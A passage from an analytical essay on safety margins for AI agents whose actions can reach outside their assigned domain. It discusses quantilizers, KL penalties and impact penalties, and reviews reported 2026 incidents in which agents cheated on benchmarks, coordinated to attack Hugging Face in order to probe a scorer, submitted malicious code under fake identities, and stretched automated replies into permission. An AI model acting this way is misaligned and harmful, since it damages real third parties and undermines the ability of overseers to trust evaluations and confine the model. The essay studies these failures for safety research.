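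A rarer exploit can raise the average reward more while using less of the budget. For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds at least 1 to the average and uses about 0.013 nats of the budget. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 and uses about 0.0003 nats.

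With light tails, a small divergence allows only a small change in average reward. If the errors are also independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably aren't independent in practice.

They also tested two open reward models, and most of the evidence suggested light tails. They searched for text that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would score very highly. Producing their highest-scoring text 1% of the time would take more than 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They caution that they couldn't search every possible text and that future reward models might have heavier tails.

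Bounded utility rules out the runaway case. The room's controller can't score above 1, so a plan that gains 0.001 and is followed 9.5% of the time adds less than 0.0001 to its expected utility. Following the plan that often would use about 1 nat. If the designers subtract 0.01 of utility per nat, the controller would lose about a hundred times what it gains.

We can work out how often it would follow the plan instead. In the proofs by Kwa and colleagues, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each outcome's probability by an exponential function of its reward. So if two plans differ only in an outside action, this policy multiplies the odds between them by e^(gain/penalty rate), where the penalty rate is the penalty per nat. If the outside action has no drawback for the agent, the gain is at most λ.

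To compare the methods, suppose all ordinary plans score the same, and one in a million trusted plans acts outside the domain without penalty and scores slightly more. Under each method, the agent acts outside the domain with the following probability.

| Rule for choosing | Gain of 0.001 | Gain of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 100% | 100% |
| Satisficer | depends on its search | depends on its search |
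| KL budget of 1 nat | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| KL penalty of 0.01 per nat | 1.1 in a million | 2.2% |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/e | 2.7 in a million | 2.7 in a million |

The size of the gain matters only under the penalty, so path strength itself provides a margin only there. At a gain of about 0.14, the outside plan becomes as likely as all the ordinary plans together. The margin also depends on the penalty's weight staying fixed. Developers often adjust that weight during training to keep the divergence near a target, which turns the penalty back into a budget. In practice ordinary plans differ in quality, and an agent with a budget would use most of it to find better ones. As it runs out of improvements inside the room, more of the budget is left for the leak.

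Designers could impose a bound on a goal that doesn't naturally have one, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this can distort the goal. A trading system whose rewards stop at a fixed limit has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

### Finding a distribution to trust

A quantilizer is only as safe as its trusted distribution, because the bound protects people only from things the engineers rarely do. If 5% of the engineers' plans involve pressuring the landlord, and those plans work best, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 will pressure the landlord every time.

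Learning the distribution from records is also a problem, because 10,000 recorded plans are too few to tell whether a type of plan has a probability of one in a million or one in 100,000. If a learned model puts the probability at one in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could choose that type of plan 1% of the time.

Designers can avoid estimating such small probabilities by collecting real plans. If engineers write 100 plans independently and the system picks the best, it can pick an interfering plan only if at least one engineer wrote one. The chance of that is at most 100 × p, the same limit as for q = 0.01. But every decision requires 100 plans from engineers, so designers would like to train a system to do this instead. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, someone who helped write a proposal for risk-averse AI says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

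*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tests approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a reward that only roughly matched the real aim. One task rewarded a car for being far to the right when it was supposed to reach a finish line. Another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward when it was supposed to move forward without falling. The third was a pinball game in which trapping the ball between two bumpers earned points indefinitely. People supplied 901, 3,835 and 380 demonstrations respectively. Carey ranked the demonstrations by the flawed reward and trained each quantilizer to imitate the top-ranked fraction.

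Agents trained only to maximize the reward exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better at the real aim. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The networks also only approximated a quantilizer, so the p/q bound may not hold for them.

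The paper's theory has another condition, which concerns the hidden part of the real aim that the designers left out of the stated reward. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the hidden part can't be very good for any plan. Otherwise, good plans can offset bad ones in the average. Suppose nine plans in ten have a hidden value of +1 and the tenth has −9. The average is zero, so the trusted distribution looks harmless, yet a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may choose the tenth plan every time. If the hidden part has a lower limit but no upper one, either imitation or maximizing gives a better guarantee. If it has neither limit, only imitation gives a guarantee.

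Limiting the search also gives up useful plans. If the only cure for a disease is a one-in-a-million plan, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it. A smaller q helps only if the ranking is good. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random among plans scoring above some threshold, which is close to what a quantilizer does. If the errors in the scores are heavy-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has a much lighter tail, raising the threshold eventually makes the agent no more useful than one that picks at random from the trusted plans.

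### Many decisions and many programs

The bound of p/q applies to one choice. If the controller quantilizes afresh every hour, it makes 8,760 choices in a year. With p at one in a million and q = 0.01, its chance of interfering at least once could reach about 58%, compared with under 1% for the engineers.

Quantilizing each step separately gives weaker protection against plans that take several steps. Suppose interfering with the power company takes three steps, and an engineer takes each one independently with a probability of 1%, so the probability of all three is one in a million. A controller that quantilizes each step with q = 0.01 may take all three with certainty. If it quantilizes once over complete plans, the probability is at most one in 10,000.

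Choosing a plan for the whole year at once restores the bound, but the controller then selects from the best 1% only once instead of thousands of times. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* offers a compromise, extending quantilization to multi-step problems by assuming that costs are independent. Its author shows that a computer can find the resulting policy in polynomial time, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The assumption seems unlikely to hold for a leak that takes three coordinated steps to use, since each step may be harmless alone.

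An agent with limited search might also start a program without that limit. MIRI replies that building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If handing decisions to a maximizer is very unlikely under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer will rarely do it. This reply is sound, but it depends on what engineers ordinarily do. If one engineer in fifty would hand the heating over to optimization software, and those plans score best, a quantilizer with q = 0.02 may always do the same. The bound also doesn't cover the program that ranks the plans. If that program runs an open-ended search of its own, it may act outside the domain before the quantilizer has chosen anything.

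### Charging for impact

Designers can also leave the search alone and change what the agent searches for. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give an AI the objective

U = u − μR.

Here u is the agent's ordinary goal, R measures how much the agent changes the world, and μ sets how heavily R counts. The value of u has an upper limit, so no success is large enough to justify an enormous impact.

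Such a penalty lowers the agent's score for acting outside the domain. If a message to the power company would add 0.002 to μR, no leak with a path strength below 0.002 makes the message worth sending. Even a maximizer would therefore ignore sufficiently weak leaks, provided R counts the right things.

That is hard to arrange, because everything an AI does has some effect on the distant future, if only on the positions of atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with the AI to one in which a faulty wire prevented anyone from switching it on. They want to ignore changes that nobody could have predicted. Suppose the AI serves apricots instead of biscuits to a capricious voter, who then tips a very close election. The effect is large, but they wouldn't count it as high impact, because many small accidents could have had the same effect.

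One of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures uses billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any possible combination of their values. They hope that an AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of these facts. But with billions of facts, almost any exact combination is extremely improbable with or without the AI, so R could stay tiny even if the AI shifted many of them. They allow for softer versions of the measure, and a softer version seems necessary.

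Setting μ is also risky. Designers could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it in steps until the AI becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might do nothing for a million of these steps and become dangerous at the next. There may be no safe value, since news that an AI had done anything might affect economic policy or later AI development.

They suggest getting useful work from such an AI by exempting particular effects from the penalty. In one scheme, two AIs each compute one coordinate for a laser that must deflect an asteroid. Each is penalized only for its impact in worlds where the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so giving the correct coordinate has little impact. The scheme fails if either AI can observe that the other is running.

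Small impacts from many AIs may also add up. The AI calculates R with its own probability estimates, which it might change. Like the earlier penalty for a cold corridor, R gives the AI a new reason to control outside variables.

### Leaving a path out of the objective

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, avoid adding a new reason of this kind. They call part of the world, such as a user's political beliefs, delicate if a good reward for it is hard to write and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. During training, they score each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under a default action.

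For the room, this means scoring a message to the power company as if the company would ignore it. The message then gains the controller nothing, however strong the real path of influence is. The diagram of the objective has no arrow from the controller's decision to the company, so the controller has no instrumental control incentive to influence the company.

The paper illustrates this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. The path-specific agent takes the long path, because its objective assumes that the person will stay put. But if one of its random actions happens to push the person in, it then takes the short path. Likewise, a controller trained this way would still use an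 opportunity outside the room that it hadn't tried to create.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated recommendation system whose users come to like whatever it shows them. Over 100 runs, users' preferences drifted less than with ordinary training, and the recommendations were about as accurate. But preferences still drifted, as they did even when the system recommended articles at random. So the method needs the robustness to unintentional influence that Carey asks for, and Farquhar and colleagues say this robustness is hard to prove.

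Designers also have to know what would have happened under the default action. Experiments alone can't establish this beyond a single step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. Above all, they need a causal diagram that includes the path they want the agent to ignore. If they leave out a telephone line or a shared password, the method gives no protection against it.

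## Whether more capable systems use fainter paths

Even a crude search can find a path that is missing from its designers' diagram. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes circuits that exploited radio signals from nearby computers. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best-scoring designs of each generation and recombines them. It had to wire ten transistors into a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit whose output repeats at a steady frequency. A computer set up each design as a real circuit on a board of programmable switches and scored its output.

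Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. Some circuits scored highly without oscillating stably, apparently because they amplified radio signals from PCs in the laboratory, using the board's printed tracks as an aerial. The scoring sampled the output for only two thousandths of a second, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to score well. The scoring also rewarded any strong output, even noise, because evolution otherwise had little to build on.

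Bird and Layzell had guarded against one outside signal, the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity. Their scoring rule gave no credit for matching the target at frequencies of 60 Hz or below. That dealt with the hum but not the radio signals.

The circuits that relied on radio signals from the PCs put out only 10 to 50 millivolts, compared with at least 100 for the working oscillators. The radio-reliant circuits still earned high scores, so the path from the PCs to the score was not weak. A system that can amplify a physically faint signal can get a large effect from it.

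Some other circuits stopped oscillating when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits needed the oscilloscope measuring them. The researchers simulated the oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected, but the simulation did not oscillate. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation contains only the outside influences its designer thought to include. This limitation also applies to measuring λ in a simulator.

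The experiment shows that a search can find an inbound path its designers overlooked, but it doesn't compare weaker searches with stronger ones. The circuits also couldn't influence the PCs, so they used an outside variable without controlling it.

### Changing the training or the agent

A system may also ignore a path until somebody changes how it learns. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study learners whose behaviour changes the data they later receive. A system that recommends articles can improve its results by predicting its users' tastes better, or by changing who its users are. Its designers want the first and hope the incentive for the second stays hidden, meaning the system doesn't act on it. Krueger and his co-authors warn that changing the learning algorithm or training regime can reveal such an incentive.

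Suppose the controller in the room at 23 °C learns only from each day's score, so it never gets credit for changing the tenants' habits, which takes weeks. The owner then runs ten such controllers in ten rooms for a month and copies the best one into the other rooms. If one controller happens to have taught its tenants to keep the window shut, the owner will probably copy it. This selection rewards using the path through the tenants, even though no controller has become more capable and the path is as strong as before. The original training didn't reward this because the benefit came too late to affect the day's score, not because the path was weak or rarely open.

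Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built four reinforcement learning environments, each with a stated reward that only roughly matched the true one. They varied the agents' capability through model size, training time, observation noise, and how finely the agents could control their actions. More capable agents often got more of the stated reward and less of the true one. In some cases, behaviour shifted abruptly at a threshold of capability, and true reward fell sharply.

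A flawed reward differs from a leak because the flaw can lie entirely inside the task. If the result extends to leaks, it applies mostly to paths that few plans reach, because a larger model or longer training helps an agent find rare plans. Of the other two measures, clearer observations could let an agent notice when a path that is seldom open has opened, and finer control could let it exploit an effect too small for a less precise agent to use.

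The abrupt shifts matter for any safety margin, and they are roughly what one would expect of a maximizer, whose choice can flip when its ability rises only slightly. In the ventilation example, where the message needed a 10% chance of working to break even, a controller whose chance of success rises from 9% to 11% goes from never sending it to always sending it. Trained agents aren't exact maximizers, so this may not be what happened in the experiments. Even so, a long run of good behaviour from weaker agents doesn't rule out a sudden change in the next one.

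### More reasoning, more exploits

Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) told language models to win against a strong chess engine. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they act, often tampered with the game without being prompted to. The older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work. Tampering could turn a likely loss into a win, so the path here was strong. It was faint only in the sense that a model had to think of it.

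*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests many models from all the leading AI companies. It finds that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increases how often models exploit flaws in a task. Models also exploit these flaws more when they spend more effort on reasoning.

Of all the results on recent systems, the finding about effort comes closest to varying optimization power by itself. Giving a model more time to reason makes it search more thoroughly without changing its training, whereas different models also differ in training. The finding supports the idea that a stronger search reaches paths that a weaker one misses, at least when the difficulty lies in finding them. It doesn't show whether the extra reasoning also makes models use paths with smaller gains.

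The paper acknowledges that the finding about training is harder to interpret, because two explanations can't be separated without access to the companies' training environments. Training may have rewarded particular exploits, which the models then carried over to new tasks, or it may teach a general style of reasoning that leads to exploits. The first explanation is the reinforcement argument again, except that here training did reward something similar. In most of the test environments, at least one model rarely used exploits.

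### When exploits count towards capability

Testing whether more capable systems use fainter paths requires a measure of capability that doesn't depend on using them. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its testers detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model they had evaluated in the same software setup. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids.

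| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the estimates robust. If cheating counts as success, models that cheat more look more capable, and a chart of cheating against capability would slope upwards even if the two were unrelated. Counting it as failure creates the opposite bias, because a model gets no credit for a task it cheated on but could have solved honestly.

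METR adds that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Some of the paths were hard to find, but they were strong, since a successful exploit could earn full credit for the task.

### Seven hundred agents and a check that may not have existed

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. It intended them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another safety organisation, Redwood Research, examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

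By then the agents already had a way to produce the answers their tasks asked for. They didn't rely on it because they believed the scorer would also check how they had got those answers. They attacked another company to get past that check, which, according to METR, OpenAI hadn't implemented.

This resembles the false memory model that is a concern in the BoMAI paper. In the agents' world model, information from Hugging Face could determine whether they passed. In reality they probably didn't need it, so even a correct measurement of λ might have given no warning of the attack.

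Mistakes in the benchmark gave many of the agents impossible tasks. An agent with an impossible task scores nothing by staying within its domain, so it loses nothing by leaving. The Hugging Face case therefore fits the argument that an agent with nothing to lose will use any open path, however faint. It is weaker evidence about agents that are doing well inside their domains.

The number of agents also made a difference, because a path that few plans reach can become easy for a group to reach. Suppose each agent has a one-in-20,000 chance of setting up a place to exchange messages. Among 20,000 independent agents, there is about a 63% chance that at least one does, and the others then only have to find it.

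METR also found that some agents took part in experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, to gain information for the others. A margin calculated for one agent doesn't cover this. Suppose an experiment makes one agent give up a guaranteed score of 1, but has a 1% chance of raising 1,000 other agents' scores from 0 to 1. An agent that cares only about its own score should refuse, even though the group would gain 10 in expectation and lose 1.

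The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and over a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading. The data also missed a small part of the activity. Several models took part, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, but the incident wasn't a controlled comparison between them.

### AISI's comparisons between models

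The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has made more direct comparisons. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), AISI used an automated monitor to search records of cybersecurity tests and counted any action that the rules prohibited or that fell outside the task's scope. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, although nobody had prompted it to. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol as 12.6%.

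AISI found no clear trend with capability and suggests that the details of a model's training matter a great deal. This is evidence against a simple rule that stronger models stray more. But the monitor may miss some attempts, so the measured rates are lower bounds, and it might miss more in models that are better at concealment. If the monitor catches every attempt by a model that cheats 10% of the time, but only half the attempts by a stronger model that cheats 20% of the time, both appear to cheat 10% of the time.

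A week later, one of AISI's own tests went wrong. Agents with access to the open internet were asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

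Mythos 5 strayed in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or 3%. If the two were equally likely to stray and the runs were independent, Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the ten cases only about 2% of the time. But the runs weren't fully independent, because later agents found and used public messages and materials that one agent had left behind.

The other five models had no such incidents, but they were run only 44 times in total, or about nine times each. A model with a true incident rate of 21% would have no incidents in nine runs about 12% of the time, so these counts are weak evidence about any one of the five.

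In October 2026, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had disabled the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally available models. Anthropic also replayed the run with several models, starting each from the same point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

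All the models started from the same point, so none had to find its own way there. The gap therefore depends less on search than on what each model tended to do once the opportunity was close. The comparison is probably unfair to Mythos 5, because the replay starts from a record in which that model had gone badly wrong. The other models might do worse if they started from points in their own worst runs.

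AISI rebuilt the test as a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. AISI also edited the summary the model received to describe the target as a real person unconnected with the test. This didn't lower the attack rate, according to The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The same article reports that Mythos 5 produced reasoning biased towards continuing its approach more often than Anthropic's less capable models did.

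The clearest upward trend comes from three OpenAI models that AISI tested in a simulation with their cybersecurity filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope: 0% for GPT-5.5, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra, the newest. Astra still occasionally completed such an attack when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

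These figures reflect both willingness and skill, because they count only completed attacks. If two models each attempted the attack in 30% of runs, but one succeeded in a fifth of its attempts and the other in almost all of them, they would complete it in about 6% and 29% of runs. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since AISI also says that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

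Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI thinks the main limitation is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

### Tests in which the stronger model strayed less

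The same two models rank the other way round in OpenAI's own tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. OpenAI also reports that Astra was significantly less likely to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work.

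Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that Astra completed AISI's hardest simulated network in all 11 uninterrupted runs, while Sol never did. So the more capable model strayed more on AISI's test and less on OpenAI's.

The Ukrainian site Finance.ua adds in *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI built the test after the Hugging Face incident and ran GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards. If Astra kept its safeguards, they could explain part of the gap. OpenAI also had good reason to train its next model against a failure it had just seen, but a model can learn to avoid one kind of target without learning to stay within its task in general. A score of 0% is stronger evidence when there are more runs, and no failures in 100 runs would still be compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%.

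Anthropic and AISI found something similar in their October investigations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and that the two organisations disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. If they recognised the tests, the results would be a poor basis for estimating a margin, because they wouldn't show whether the models stay inside their domain when they don't suspect a test.

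GPT-5.6 Sol appears in four of these comparisons, and its rate varies enormously.

| What counts as straying | GPT-5.6 Sol | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned action on the live internet (AISI) | 1 of 35 runs, about 3% | Mythos 5: 9 of 43, about 21% |
| Completing an out-of-scope attack in simulation (Help Net Security) | 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% |
| Attempted cheating in cybersecurity tests (Axios) | 12.6% | |
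| Going beyond the authorised target (Socket) | 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

All these rates come from the same model, so differences in capability can't explain why the highest is about 17 times the lowest. Differences in definitions, tasks, instructions and safeguards must account for most of that gap. Since they can change one model's rate this much, a fourfold or fivefold gap between two models may also come from something other than capability.

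### What else changes between one model and the next

Training is the hardest of these factors to rule out, because a newer model usually differs from the previous one in both ability and training. One of METR's proposals for investigating incidents, according to The Decoder, is to check whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded the misbehaviour. An outside tester who sees only the finished model can't check this. If those runs did reward it, a more capable model with different training might not misbehave at all.

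Instructions also have large effects. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues measured how 12 features of a model's situation affect unsanctioned behaviour. The largest effects came from the goals the model was given, conflicts between goals, instructions about whether to act independently, and explicit discouragement of actions people wouldn't approve of. OpenAI points out that in AISI's July incident, nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the open internet. The prompt did name the networks in scope and some systems that weren't.

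Testers often switch off safeguards to see what a model can do, so the results are a poor guide to ordinary use. They also tend to study situations where they expect trouble. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges the criticism that researchers find concerning behaviour by deliberately searching for it. AISI's simulation of attacks on open-source software, for example, drew on incidents in which models had already misbehaved. Such a test can show whether a new model repeats an old failure, but its failure rates don't apply to other tasks.

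Going out of scope doesn't show that the path was weak. An agent with open internet access and no filters can get out easily, and a successful exploit might let it complete the whole task. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that under those conditions he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". An attack also doesn't show that a path to the agent's goal existed, since the agent may have been mistaken.

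Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed are closer to an example of a path that is seldom open. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. To look for similar cases, the company scanned a large collection of transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the scan. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

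A margin depends on how often a model uses an opening when there is one. The rate of four in 9.2 million doesn't measure this, because a flagged transcript might contain nothing more than a web address. If only eight of the transcripts had involved a usable opening, the models would have used half of them, but if a million had, the rate would be four in a million. The incidents do show that a path that is closed almost all the time can still lead to real harm when it opens.

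### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to vary path strength and capability separately. *Propensity Inference* has part of the design needed, since it compares the effects of different features across groups of models of differing capability. But its largest effects concern goals and instructions, and a full test would also need to vary how much an agent gains by acting outside its domain.

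Such an experiment could use a sealed simulation of the room. The researchers would keep the instructions and safeguards fixed, and set the gain from adjusting the building's ventilation to 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 of the score. They would run one model with three limits on its reasoning, so that its training stayed the same. To test the three kinds of faintness separately, other versions could change how often the ventilation system is accessible or how hard it is to find. The controller would need a solvable task inside the room, because an impossible one would remove most of its reason to stay there.

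If adjusting the ventilation takes effort away from the room, those who believe in a margin would expect the model to ignore the smallest gain, and perhaps to start pursuing it as the limit on reasoning rises. If the adjustment takes nothing away from the room, those who think any open path is too much would expect a maximizer to make it as readily for a gain of 0.001 as for 0.1. A model that stayed inside the room in both cases would suggest that trained systems are less like maximizers than either side assumes.

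The experiment would need about 2,300 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 1% from a rate of 2%, by the usual statistical standard. Testing each of three gains with each of three limits on reasoning makes nine conditions, or about 21,000 runs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a single benchmark in July 2026, so a large AI company could run an experiment of this size.

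## Whether a measured path strength holds against a stronger optimizer

Such an experiment can underestimate λ, because λ is a maximum and the experiment covers only the values somebody tried, on the paths that existed at the time, with the agent that took part. Suppose the building's owner runs one on the controller of the 23 °C room and finds that outside variables change its score by less than 0.001. This doesn't show that λ is below 0.001. If λ is below 0.001, the controller will stay inside as long as every way of acting outside lowers its score by at least 0.001, because control of an outside variable can't gain it more than λ.

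### Values that ordinary conditions never reach

As before, the wall between the controller's room and the unheated room next door passes 1% of the temperature difference each hour, and the controller's heater closes half the gap to 23 °C. While the heater works, the neighbouring room can be as cold as −2.5 °C without pushing the controller's room out of its half-degree band. An estimate of λ from a year of records without a heater failure would therefore be zero.

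Suppose the heater fails once a year for 20 hours, and the room slowly cools towards the temperature of the room next door. If the room next door is at 13 °C, the controller's room leaves the band after about 3 hours and spends the other 17 outside it. If the room next door is at 17 °C, the controller's room spends about 13 hours outside. An engineer who sees only temperatures between those two values will measure a difference of about 3.6 hours, or 0.0004 of the year, which is well within the limit. But if the controller persuades the neighbour to heat the room next door to 23 °C, its own room never leaves the band. Over this wider range λ is about 17 hours, or 0.0019 of the year, which is nearly five times the measured value and above the limit.

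Extrapolating from ordinary conditions doesn't fix this. A straight line through the values at 13 and 17 °C predicts about 8 hours outside the band when the neighbour is at 23 °C, but the true figure is zero.

The gap can be much wider if the outside variable has many parts. A building with 20 ventilation dampers, each open or shut, has 1,048,576 possible arrangements. Even if the arrangement changes every hour, a year's records cover at most 8,760 of them, or under 1%. If a single arrangement would save the controller 50 hours a year, the records probably don't include it. A controller with a good model of the building's air flow could still find it, since picking out one arrangement takes only about 20 bits of search.

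Measuring λ is therefore a search too. Testers look for the outside values with the largest effect, and the largest effect they find is only a lower bound on λ. An agent that searches better than they do may find a larger effect. One response is to test with the strongest searchers available. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that continuously try to reach the live internet from inside its research systems, escape security boundaries, or contact agents they should be isolated from. This is a much harder test than watching ordinary use, but a new model still trains in a sandbox that only its predecessors have attacked.

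An upper bound on λ has to come from reasoning about the room. The neighbour's temperature matters only while the heater is off or catching up afterwards, which is about one day a year, so its λ can't be much above 1/365, or about 0.003. This bound is looser than the measurement, but it holds however capable the controller is, provided the heater fails no more often than expected and the neighbour's room never gets extremely cold.

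### Paths that the agent builds or strengthens

Because λ is defined for policies that leave the outside alone, it doesn't cover plans that first change how the outside connects to the room.

The heater failure loses the controller about 16 hours a year, or nearly 0.002, when the neighbour's room is at 15 °C. The controller could avoid this loss by getting the staff to connect the room to the building's central heating plant and remove the old heater. There might be a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that the owner shuts the plant for the winter, which would spoil half the year. That is an expected loss of 0.0005, so the controller does better by connecting. But connecting also raises the plant's path strength from almost nothing to 0.5. If the owner later starts to talk about closing the plant, and the chance rises to one in ten, preventing the closure would gain the controller 0.05, which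 is fifty times the owner's original limit.

The controller had no incentive to keep λ low, so it gave up its isolation for a small improvement. It need not have planned this. An owner who wants the margin to last would have to forbid such changes or penalize the controller for making them.

Other people can also strengthen a path. Suppose someone props open a door between the two rooms, and the heat passing through each hour rises from 1% to 10% of the temperature difference. If the neighbour's room is at 15 °C, the heater can no longer keep up and its room settles at about 21.7 °C, always outside its band, whereas it stays inside the band if the neighbour's room is at 23 °C. Opening the door raises the neighbour's λ from about 0.002 to nearly 1, although the link is only ten times as strong.

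In principle, a designer could treat every possible connection as another outside variable and measure λ for each combination. But the designer would have to think of every connection first, and just thirty of them have over a billion combinations. It is easier to stop the agent from adding connections, but then the margin holds only if the agent can't get past the lock on the connection box.

Paths that run through people can also change once those people know about the agent. Everitt and colleagues point out that most of their definitions involve hypothetical changes to what an agent can observe or control, and that other agents may behave differently after such a change. A neighbour who learns that the controller wants the room next door kept warm might ask for something in return. A test that sets the neighbour's thermostat by hand would miss this because it doesn't require the neighbour's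 cooperation.

### Many tasks and many paths

A small risk on each task can become a near certainty over a long deployment. If each task has an independent 0.001 chance of opening a path to the outside, the chance of at least one opening in 10,000 tasks is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.99995.

On average there would be ten openings. To keep the chance of even one below 1%, the risk per task would have to be about one in a million.

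It matters whether the openings are independent. If they all depend on the contractor's maintenance account, the chance of any opening in a given year is only 0.1%, but then all 10,000 tasks have one, so the average is still ten openings a year. The shared cause makes years with openings rarer, but in those years it gives the agent far more time to notice the opening and learn how to use it.

To act outside its domain, an agent must find an opening and prefer to use it. A more persistent agent is more likely to find one. If each attempt has a 0.001 chance of success, an agent that gives up after ten attempts succeeds about 1% of the time, while one that makes a thousand succeeds about 63% of the time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives persistence as a reason why long-running models have more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

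Many weak paths can also add up, and an agent can make them add up to more than chance would. Suppose each of 400 outside variables, such as blinds, doors and other tenants' thermostats, raises or lowers the room's score by 0.0001, so each has a λ of 0.0002. If they vary independently, most of their effects cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of √400 × 0.0001, or 0.002. An agent that controls all of them can push them in the same direction and gain 400 × 0.0001, or 0.04. Using the score's standard deviation to estimate the agent's possible gain would thus understate it by a factor of 20. With 40,000 such variables, each with a hundredth of the effect, the agent could gain just as much, but the standard deviation would be ten times smaller.

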